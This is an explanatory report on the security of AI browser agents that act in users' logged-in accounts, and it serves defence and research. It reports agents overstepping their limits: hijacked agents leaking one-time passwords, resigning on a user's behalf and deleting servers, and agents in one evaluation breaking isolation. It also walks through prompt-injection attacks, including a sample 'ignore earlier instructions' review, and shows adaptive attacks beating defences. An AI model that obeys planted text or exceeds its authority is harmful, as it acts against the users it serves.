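# Secure Architectures and Verifiable Guardrails for AI Browser Agents That Handle User Data

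## How browser agents work and why they expose user data

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. The user describes a task, such as renewing a parking permit, in ordinary language, and the agent works through the pages needed to complete it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity all offer browser agents. Most of these agents can work inside accounts the user has already logged in to. Much of their usefulness comes from this access, because a good share of what people do on the web requires a login. The same access means that an agent's mistakes take effect in the user's name and with the user's money.

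Strangers can cause these mistakes deliberately by writing web page text meant to steer the agent. It is still an open question what conditions such an agent must meet to handle personal data safely, and who could check that it meets them. Proposed answers include training the model to resist manipulation, enforcing rules with ordinary software, and having outsiders audit the companies involved.

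### The observe-then-act loop

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a safer agent design from Microsoft and two European research institutes, describes the cycle that browser agents follow. The agent observes the current page, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs something from the user. The model chooses each action based on its context, meaning all of its current input: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the record of earlier observations and actions.

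Some browser agents observe a page by taking a screenshot and having a model interpret the image. Others read an accessibility snapshot, which is a text outline of the page. Software builds this outline from the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. A button takes up one line, which gives its type, label and a short reference code, such as `button "Submit" e12`. To press that button, the model issues a click command with the code e12 and receives an updated outline. Playwright, a common tool for automating browsers, gives agents these outlines by default.

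A browser agent has only a few actions, such as clicking, typing and going to an address, but what each one does depends almost entirely on the page. A dedicated tool for sending email has a known effect, but a click may follow a link or delete an account, as Zverev and colleagues point out, and the software around the model can't predict which because the page's scripts and the site's servers determine the result. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a rival design from Berkeley, makes the same point with a shop, where the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement.

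The clicks that matter most for security are consequential actions, meaning those that use the authority of the user's account, such as buying, sending or deleting.

### Why the agent has the user's logins

When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the site treats any request that carries it as coming from the account holder. When an agent works in the user's own browser, the browser attaches the same cookie to the agent's requests, so the site treats them as the user's. The model does not need the password or the cookie, so hiding them from it does not reduce what it can do with the account.

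Vendors present access to the user's signed-in accounts as the main reason to use the browser. OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent, for tasks that need the user's signed-in state, such as those in LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal company tools. Anthropic's agent also shares the browser's login state, according to *Use Claude Code with Chrome*. A Chrome profile comes with cookies, session storage, tokens that let one online service act on another for the user, and the saved passwords that Chrome fills in, according to *Codex for Chrome*, a practitioner's guide (Vaughan, 2026).

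Anyone who holds a valid session cookie can often enter an account without a password. When OpenAI retired its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, it asked workplace administrators to remind people that cookie and session files are sensitive data, and warned users against sharing them with anyone they don't trust (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

### Origins and the same-origin policy

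Browsers already have a strong rule for keeping websites apart. It separates them by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. An online shop and a webmail service have different origins, and so do the encrypted (https) and unencrypted (http) versions of the same shop, because their schemes differ.

A browser's same-origin policy limits how code from one origin can interact with content from another. If a user has webmail open in one tab and a malicious page in the next, the policy stops the malicious page's scripts from reading the messages, even though the browser holds the cookie for the mailbox.

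The same-origin policy applies to code, not to the user, who can read a message in one tab and paste it into another. A browser agent acts as the user does. If it opens the mailbox, reads a message and types it into a form on another site, no script from one site has touched the other, so the policy has nothing to block. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, calls the policy "effectively useless" against an agent that follows a stranger's instructions. Tests of agentic browsers in 2026 found frequent breaches of the separation between origins, according to *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.

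People want browser agents to carry data from one origin to another. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a user asks for laptop specifications from several retailers, compiled into a comparison in a note-taking app. Every useful step of that task moves data across origins, so a ban on all such transfers would block it.

There is a second difficulty, which I'd expect to outlast any repair of the first.

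A single origin usually contains text from many people. A site operator (the party that runs a website) routinely serves pages that mix its own text with customers' reviews and the reader's private account details. The browser assigns all of this to one origin, and only the operator knows for certain who wrote which part.

### Prompt injection and the attacker's three positions

Indirect prompt injection, the form that concerns browser agents, means placing text or images in content the agent reads in order to change what it does. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text through the same channel and may treat text from either as an instruction. The injected text can be invisible to people. For example, white text on a white background looks like empty space to a person, but a model can still read it as ordinary words.

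In an example adapted from Zverev and colleagues, a shop page offers a pair of earbuds for £79. Below the price is the latest review, in which a stranger has left a star rating and an instruction telling any AI that reads the page to ignore earlier instructions and send an email to a certain address. Below the review is the user's saved payment card, with its last four digits. The shop's operator wrote the price, the stranger wrote the review, and the card details are private to the user. An unprotected agent receives all three as neighbouring lines in one outline.

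If the model obeys the review, the agent might buy something with the saved card. In Villa and Tan's version, the planted review tells the agent to post the user's card details as a reply. The reply stays within the shop's origin, so the same-origin policy would allow it even if the policy applied fully to agents. Villa and Tan leave aside reviews that only lie about a product to win the sale. Fake reviews misled human shoppers long before agents existed, and Villa and Tan consider them a problem for the shop's moderators.

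Zverev and colleagues list three positions from which an attacker can reach the agent:

- The attacker runs a whole website, for instance a phishing site, and controls everything on it. The agent has to visit the site before the attack can start.
- The attacker posts text or images on a website the user trusts, as one of its ordinary users. The shop review is an example, and the attacker needs only an account there.
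- The attacker controls an embedded frame, which is a page from another origin that appears inside a trusted page. Advertisements often arrive this way.

The same-origin policy keeps the advertisement's code in the embedded frame from accessing the shop's page. However, the agent may read the text of both together, and Villa and Tan note that once outside content is in the agent's context, no sandbox separates it from the rest.

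Choosing sites carefully protects users mainly against attackers who own a website. Anthropic advises users of its Chrome agent to start with sites they trust and to avoid those with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, this advice rules out most large online shops and every forum. Email inboxes pose much the same problem, since they contain messages from unknown senders.

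Attackers have begun to put instructions for AI systems on public web pages. Playtech describes how Google's security team searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Many of the instructions it found were harmless or educational, but some were meant to extract or destroy data. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a page that contained hidden text meant to get an automated advertising checker to approve a misleading advertisement, and on another page with 24 separate injection attempts. These findings don't establish how often such attempts have succeeded against a browser agent in a logged-in account.

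### The Comet demonstration

Brave published the best-known example in August 2025, an attack on Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. Acting as ordinary Reddit users, its researchers put instructions in a comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. A user with the page open then pressed Comet's summary button. Chaikin and Sahib explain that Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the user's request from the page's content, and the model carried out the comment's instructions.

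After asking for the summary, the user did nothing more. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then started a new login at a variant of Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end. Browsers treat that as a different host, so the existing login did not apply, and Perplexity emailed a one-time password. The agent went to Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the password, and posted it with the email address in a reply to the original comment. Anyone with both could take over the user's Perplexity account.

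People routinely take each of these steps in their own browsers, so a filter that judged actions one at a time would have had trouble detecting the attack. The sequence of steps, and how little it had to do with the user's request, revealed the attack. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open someone's email, send messages and read every logged-in site to summarise a Reddit discussion. It doesn't, but Comet could do all of this because the agent's authority came from the browser session and had no connection to the task.

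Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had an initial fix two days later. A retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added that further tests had shown the flaw was still not fully fixed.

Brave was building a competing agent at the time, and the victim was part of a staged demonstration, so the case shows what was possible but is not evidence of actual losses. The weakness does not seem to have been unique to Comet. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures found it across the industry. In July 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) mentioned that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials.

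### The products in December 2026

Google builds its Gemini model into Chrome as an agent called auto browse. According to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans had it first, and Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India on 3 December 2026. The Google vice president who announced the change said he had used the agent to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter, which suggests the kind of data it handles. According to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, Google trains Gemini to detect known injection attacks, and auto browse pauses for confirmation before certain sensitive tasks.

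Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic extension, a small program that a user adds to the browser. It became available on all paid Claude plans on 26 August 2026 and works only in Chrome on desktop computers, as the Japanese trade publication @IT reports in *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026). Before this release, the user approved every action. Claude can now act without those approvals while a safety classifier, an automated check, examines each action before it happens, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains. The side panel starts in this automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, though the user can switch to another.

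OpenAI has rearranged its products more than anyone. It launched Atlas in October 2025, at first only for Apple's macOS, as Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) records, and shut it down on 9 August 2026, after about nine months. Its functions now live in three places:

- The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser of its own. The user signs in to sites there, and ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
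- A cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents complete tasks remotely.
- The ChatGPT extension works in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is already signed in.

These choices affect how much a successful injection can reach. The app's built-in browser doesn't use the Chrome profile, so an agent there starts without the user's Chrome logins, while the extension has them from the start. Since an update on 15 October 2026, the extension can read the user's open tabs and, in ChatGPT's Work mode for longer tasks, send messages and fill out forms, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (2026). When installed, it requests permission to read and change data on all websites, and it then asks the user before entering each new one, according to OKDiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), which put the number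 of users at 8 million.

Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant in the Edge browser. Edge also runs the ChatGPT extension, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, so one browser may host agents from two companies with different safeguards.

Comet is still on the market. In June 2026 it was free on Windows, macOS, Android and iOS (Veríssimo, 2026, *Esqueça o Google*), but by September Perplexity had put control of the browser behind usage credits, which annoyed paying subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). In late November two users filed a proposed class action in San Francisco. They allege that Comet kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had turned that collection off, and one says he used the browser for online banking and to research medical conditions.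 CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* adds that Perplexity did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The allegations are unproven, and they accuse the browser's maker, rather than an outside attacker, of taking the data.

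## What it means to trust an agent with data

Someone who gives a browser agent access to their inbox relies on it, with or without good reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates the two cases using the idea of a contract, a statement of what the system should do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted only if that capability causes the trust, so a change in the capability should be able to change the trust. A user who trusts an agent because nothing has gone wrong in six months may fail this test, since an update could remove the agent's defences without affecting the user's trust.

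Trust in this sense means justified reliance on stated properties. For personal data, these are integrity, confidentiality, and disclosure that fits its context.

### Integrity, confidentiality and context

An agent has integrity if untrusted content does not determine its consequential actions. Zverev and colleagues use a strict version, in which every such action and its arguments, such as the payee and amount of a payment, must derive only from trusted data unless a human approves the action. The arguments matter because an attacker can influence them without giving the agent any instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice, and a stranger has emailed a fake one with their own account number on it. The agent does what the user asked and pays the stranger. Zverev and colleagues call this data injection, and it could happen even if the model ignored every planted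 command.

Confidentiality means that private data reaches only those allowed to read it. In Zverev and colleagues' design, each piece of data and each place the agent might send it has a set of readers. A transfer is a breach if the destination has a reader who is not in the data's set. If only Ana and Ben may read a message, the agent can copy it into Ben's private notes, but not into a document that Carla can also open.

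A disclosure can pass that check and still be wrong. Suppose a user's HR manager is allowed to see the user's medical certificate, and the user asks the agent to move a meeting with that manager. The agent does so and gives the diagnosis as the reason. The manager is authorised to know the diagnosis, but few people would want an assistant to mention it here. Privacy scholars use the term contextual integrity for the idea that information should flow according to the expectations of the setting it came from. Ordinary code can compare two reader sets, but it has no simple way to decide whether a diagnosis belongs in a message about a meeting. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) leaves this decision to users, who should check that any shared information is "appropriate for that context" before they confirm an action.

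An agent's competence at a task is separate from whether it can be trusted with data. Hale (2026) reports in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents still struggle to browse on their own. They may well improve, but an agent that gets better at filling in forms also gets better at doing so for an attacker. The Comet agent, for example, had to get through a login and a one-time password to do its damage. When researchers at the University of Washington compared seven agentic browsers, the least risky one, Firefox's AI Mode, was also the most limited.

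### Guardrails and the trusted computing base

A guardrail is any mechanism that limits what an agent can see or do. A probabilistic guardrail, such as the safety classifier in Claude in Chrome, relies on a learned model's judgment and fails at some rate. A deterministic guardrail is ordinary code that gives the same result regardless of the model's output, such as browser code that never passes the contents of embedded frames to the agent.

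Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, distinguish between what an agent will not do and what it cannot do. An outsider often can't tell which is the case. When an agent failed to read a frame in their tests, they could not always establish whether the software had withheld the frame or the model had declined to read it. Firefox was easier to judge because it shows the user the text it sends to the model.

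The failure rate matters more in security than in most engineering because attackers look for the failures. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a guardrail correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a hundred tries would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and learning from failed attempts would improve those odds.

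Deterministic guardrails can fail too, when the software correctly applies a bad rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its rule let `ping`, a command that checks whether a server is reachable, run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack that used this gap. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged, and the routine lookup of that address sent the keys to the attacker.

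Some guardrails combine deterministic code with a classifier. Code can reliably block every message labeled "health data", but a classifier may have to decide which messages get that label. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) acknowledges that in such cases only the steps after the classifier's decision are deterministic.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee depends on it, so engineers try to keep it small. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and a reference monitor. A reference monitor is a program that checks every security-relevant action against the policy before the action happens. The paper treats the model as untrusted and leaves it outside the base. If a browser agent's only protection is its model's training,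 however, the model is inside the trusted computing base, and a single bad response can break the guarantee.

### Testing, proof and attestation

Testing means running the agent on attacks or ordinary tasks and counting the outcomes. Anyone with access to the product can do it, and it works on any system, including a model nobody fully understands. It finds failures only in the cases someone thought to try.

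A proof is a mathematical argument that a program obeys a rule on every possible input. Engineers can sometimes write one for a small piece of ordinary code, such as a reference monitor, but Christodorescu and colleagues see no way to prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. Even for ordinary code, a proof covers only the rule as written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking that a policy captures what the user wanted as an open research question.

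Attestation is evidence, signed by a machine's hardware, of which software the machine is running. It is useful when the software runs on a company's server, where the user can't inspect it. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe, so an attested server could still be running code that leaks user data. To rely on a monitor in a provider's data centre, an outsider would want both a proof about the monitor's code and an attestation that the server is running that code.

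### The argument from four premises

The case against giving today's agents free use of personal accounts comes down to four premises:

1. The agent reads text that strangers wrote.
2. No one has shown that a model always refuses to follow such text.
3. The agent acts with the user's authority.
4. Nothing outside the model checks its actions.

Therefore a stranger can act as the user.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. The second premise concerns what people have shown, so the four premises together establish only that nobody can rule the attack out. That is still enough to make reliance unjustified, and researchers have carried out the attack on some products. In OpenAI's internal testing of Atlas, an attacker's email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned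 on the user's behalf.

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that lets a party with less authority use the program's authority. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for safer confirmation prompts, describes browser agents as confused deputies. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers cannot repair it in the same way.

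To escape the conclusion, a developer has to make one of the premises false.

The first premise fails if the agent reads only trusted text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, suggests limiting an email agent to trusted senders, which protects the user but makes the agent ignore everyone new. A less drastic design has a quarantined model with no tools read messages from strangers, and keeps their text away from the model that acts.

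Training and classifiers address the second premise. They can make a model follow planted text less often, but the premise requires the model to resist it always, and David C gives a reason to doubt that they will achieve this. Developers stopped SQL injection, an older attack on websites' databases, by sending commands and user data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model receives both through the same channel, so it can't separate them this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The conjecture is based on a long record of broken defences, and nobody has proved it.

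The third premise weakens when the agent has less authority. OpenAI recommends running the agent logged out when a task doesn't need an account. For tasks that do, Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box, and should have no other access to the user's session. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. After reading a shop review, the agent could do only what the reviewer could, so it couldn't pay with the user's card.

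A reference monitor makes the fourth premise false if the agent cannot bypass it. Asking the user to approve actions makes the premise partly false, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through these requests, leaving an illusion of oversight.

The Forum also recommends a shortcut based on what practitioners call the lethal trifecta. An agent is especially dangerous to private data when it can read that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, so a cautious developer allows at most two of the three. The rule protects confidentiality better than integrity, because an agent can do damage without leaking any data. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, for example, researchers from the security company Zenity got Gemini in Chrome to delete servers rented from Amazon, as SC Media reports.

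### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also overstep when nobody is attacking it. It may misread the request or pursue it in ways the user would never have allowed. The advisory firm Gartner lists mistaken reasoning and expensive wrong purchases among the risks of AI browsers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a much more serious case from July 2026. During an internal evaluation with the model's safeguards reduced, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this without an outside attacker directing them, although they weren't browser agents working in a user's accounts.

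This kind of harm does not depend on the first two premises, and keeping strangers' text away from the agent would not prevent it. Limits on authority and checks outside the model still help, because they block a forbidden action whatever caused it. That seems a good reason to put these limits and checks first, even for someone who expects models to become very hard to trick.

### The comparison with human assistants

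People give passwords to human assistants who sometimes fall for phishing emails, so it may seem unfair to ask more of software. OpenAI encourages this comparison by saying it wants users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

Employers don't rely on an assistant being impossible to fool. A sensible firm gives a new assistant access to only a few accounts and requires a second signature on large payments, which amounts to denying the third and fourth premises. The objection is right that nobody should demand perfection, but the comparison supports limiting browser agents at least as much as it supports trusting them.

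Agents also fail differently from people. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says agents remain vulnerable to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for. Many agents also run on the same model. OpenAI sent a single retrained version to all Atlas users, which spread the improvement quickly but also gave every user whatever weaknesses remained. If a thousand human assistants each have a one in a thousand chance of falling for a trick, about one will. A thousand copies of the same model may all resist it, or nearly all fall for it. An attacker can also refine the trick privately on their own copy until it works, which they can't do with a human assistant.

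A human assistant who forwards a client's tax records can lose their job or face a lawsuit, and the employer may owe compensation. An agent can't be fired or sued, so any such pressure has to fall on a company or on the user. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told the Black Hat audience that people use agentic browsers at their own risk. His warning, which comes from a security vendor, doesn't settle who is legally liable.

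### Whether to use browser agents now

Gartner took the strictest position in December 2025, recommending that enterprises block AI browsers until they can adequately manage the risks. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm as telling security chiefs to block them "in the foreseeable future". The advice was for organisations, which could lose other people's data. Gartner also worried that employees would use the browsers to complete their mandatory cybersecurity training.

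The NCSC's David C, writing the same month about language models in general, thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever totally mitigate prompt injection. He recommends designing for the remaining risk and doesn't call for a ban. But if a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Two weeks later OpenAI said much the same, that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and kept Atlas on the market. It expected to reduce the risk by finding attacks before outsiders did, retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it. OpenAI closed Atlas the following summer. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was cutting side projects, so the closure is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about safety.

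The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, argues that deterministic controls alone may reduce an agent's usefulness too much. It recommends that developers also use classifiers and train models to resist attacks, without relying on detection alone. How much these extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss a tenth of attacks would together let through one in a thousand. If all three are language models fooled by the same wording, they would let through one in ten.

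Critics doubt that such layers address the underlying design. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security objects that users are delegating authority to a system built without strong isolation or a clear permission model (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

Kohlbrenner thinks browser agents "aren't ready for the public" but may get there in time. The Zenity demonstrations, several months later, fit that view better than either a permanent ban or the vendors' confidence. All five products had flaws, but Gemini in Chrome held up noticeably better than the rest, and only Google patched everything Zenity reported. For now, email is probably the account that needs the most care, because Zenity's researchers got a hijacked Claude extension to log in to other accounts with one-time codes from the inbox, as had happened in the Comet demonstration.

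## Making the model resist manipulation, and what tests can show

The most direct way to protect a browser agent is to train its model to ignore commands from strangers. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a conference talk on the browser agents of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic, calls safety training their main defense. The training has helped, judging by the failure rates Anthropic publishes, which have fallen a long way since 2025. But those rates come from tests, and someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their inbox needs to know how it would fare against an attacker who has studied it and keeps trying.

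### Training the model to ignore planted commands

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank text by its source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then content such as web pages and emails. The training uses many examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked text. A model trained this way should treat the stranger's earbud review as information rather than as instructions, and continue with the user's task. However, the model has only learned to follow this ranking, and no separate software enforces it.

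StruQ, a defence from 2024, also changes the format of the input. Software puts the user's instruction and the outside text into separately marked fields. The developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in which the data field contains planted commands and the correct answer ignores them. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, trains the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted command. Both methods imitate the separation of commands from data that stopped SQL injection, but the imitation is incomplete because the model has only learned to treat the two fields differently.

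A developer who can't retrain a model can add wording to its input. Spotlighting marks outside text to distinguish it from the rest of the input, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model doesn't lose track of it. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with hardened developer instructions and a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

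Most vendors use several of these methods at once. When OpenAI launched Atlas, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions, and had added overlapping guardrails and new systems to detect attacks. In the same post, which Fortune (2025) quotes, he called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem".

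### Classifiers that scan pages

A classifier works alongside the agent's model. It may scan a page before the agent reads it and estimate whether the text contains an attack, or it may check the action the agent proposes, as the one in Claude in Chrome does. Many openly available attack detectors are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. A developer can add or replace a classifier without changing the agent's model.

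The designer has to choose how readily the classifier flags a page. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, of which ten contain an attack, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about a hundred false alarms and at most ten real ones. A user whose agent keeps stopping for false alarms will probably try to turn them off. A classifier that flags pages less readily avoids this problem but misses more attacks.

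Attackers can also write injections that don't look like attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) collected many successful injections that contained nothing obviously harmful and didn't openly contradict the user. Some presented the attacker's goal as a routine office procedure. A detector that sees only the page has little evidence for flagging these, because a real office procedure could read the same way.

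### OpenAI's automated attacker

Training a model to resist attacks requires many attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI trained a language model to write attacks against Atlas. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many attacks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI says this method suits the problem because the result of a serious attack may not be known until the agent has taken dozens of steps and moved money.

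The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act when it encountered the injection. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, and uses the same records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI can also feed in techniques it sees outsiders using.

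This process produced the resignation-letter attack. It also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed and that did not appear in outside reports. Some of its attacks steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

Earlier research on image-recognition systems gives some reason to expect more from this loop than from training on a fixed collection of attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training in that research gave meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's attacker also has access to the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't disclose to outsiders, and this should help it find weaknesses before outside attackers do. Outsiders can't judge how much the retraining achieved, because OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate from before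 or after it.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. It depends heavily on the attacker. A fixed test replays a collection of known injections, while an adaptive attack comes from someone who knows the defence, designs or tunes the text to beat it, and revises that text until it gets through.

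Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. In each automated attack, a program proposes some injections, scores them and uses the best to produce the next batch. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

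Under adaptive search, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of attacks on a fixed test, but more than 95% under adaptive search. Meta SecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time.

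A cleverer design called MELON did little better. It runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's task replaced by a request to summarise the same material. If the agent attempts the same action in both runs, the action was probably prompted by the material rather than the user. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

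Stacking several detectors did not help either, which supports the concern that layers made from similar models fail together. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

The team obtained these numbers by assuming an attacker with large computing resources, and in some tests its program saw the detector's confidence score, which a stranger posting a comment on a forum would not. It wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources required. However, the human competitors, who had only limited information and feedback, collectively broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69%. Withholding details from attackers therefore seems to provide less protection than one might hope.

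The 12 defences mostly came from research papers, and only some of the tests involved agents with tools. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whole browser agents on simulated websites, using an automated, adaptive attacker of the same name from Northeastern University and Mozilla. The attacker first runs the agent on an ordinary task and ranks the places on each page where a stranger could write something the agent would read. It then plants an instruction in the most promising place and runs the task again. If the attack fails, another model determines whether the agent never saw the text or saw it and ignored it, and MUZZLE changes the place or the wording accordingly.

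It found 44 attacks that ran to completion, across a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-advertising site and a database tool. The best places for an injection were usually comments and replies, which any ordinary user can post. In a few attacks the agent left the site it was working on, logged in to another with stored credentials, and deleted the user's account or data there.

In a comparison of ten runs on each of three sites, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time, while fixed templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark, succeeded 20% of the time. The 86.7% rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable current products are, because the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and had no dedicated defences against injection. The gap between the two rates is more informative, because it shows that a developer who tested only with the templates would have underestimated the danger by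 a factor of about four.

Syros and colleagues also counted partial attacks, in which the agent adopts the attacker's goal but doesn't achieve it. GPT-4o often abandoned an attack midway, especially when the next step was to delete something. In another case, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in most runs but never achieved it, which Syros and colleagues attributed to the long form it had to fill in. A more capable agent would presumably have completed the form. When a developer reports only completed attacks, some of the apparent resistance may be an inability to carry out the attack, which will disappear as agents improve.

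### The rates developers publish

Anthropic published attack success rates for its Chrome extension in 2025. It used an in-house adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment and, according to Anthropic, tried and combined many techniques already known to work. With no safeguards around the model, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, the corresponding rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

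The improved safeguards, which according to PYMNTS included better classifiers, lowered the attack success rate more than the better model did. The rates are shares of individual attacks, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts in an environment succeeded could be much higher than 1.4%, and that chance matters to a determined attacker. PYMNTS describes a rate of about 1% as still a meaningful risk.

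Other tests report how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts. In a benchmark of strong prompt injections run by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate for some rival models reached 92%.

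The kind of task matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the developer's published report on the model's tests and risks. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates are for general computer use and don't carry over directly to a browser extension, but they show that the same model can look immune in one test environment and quite vulnerable in another.

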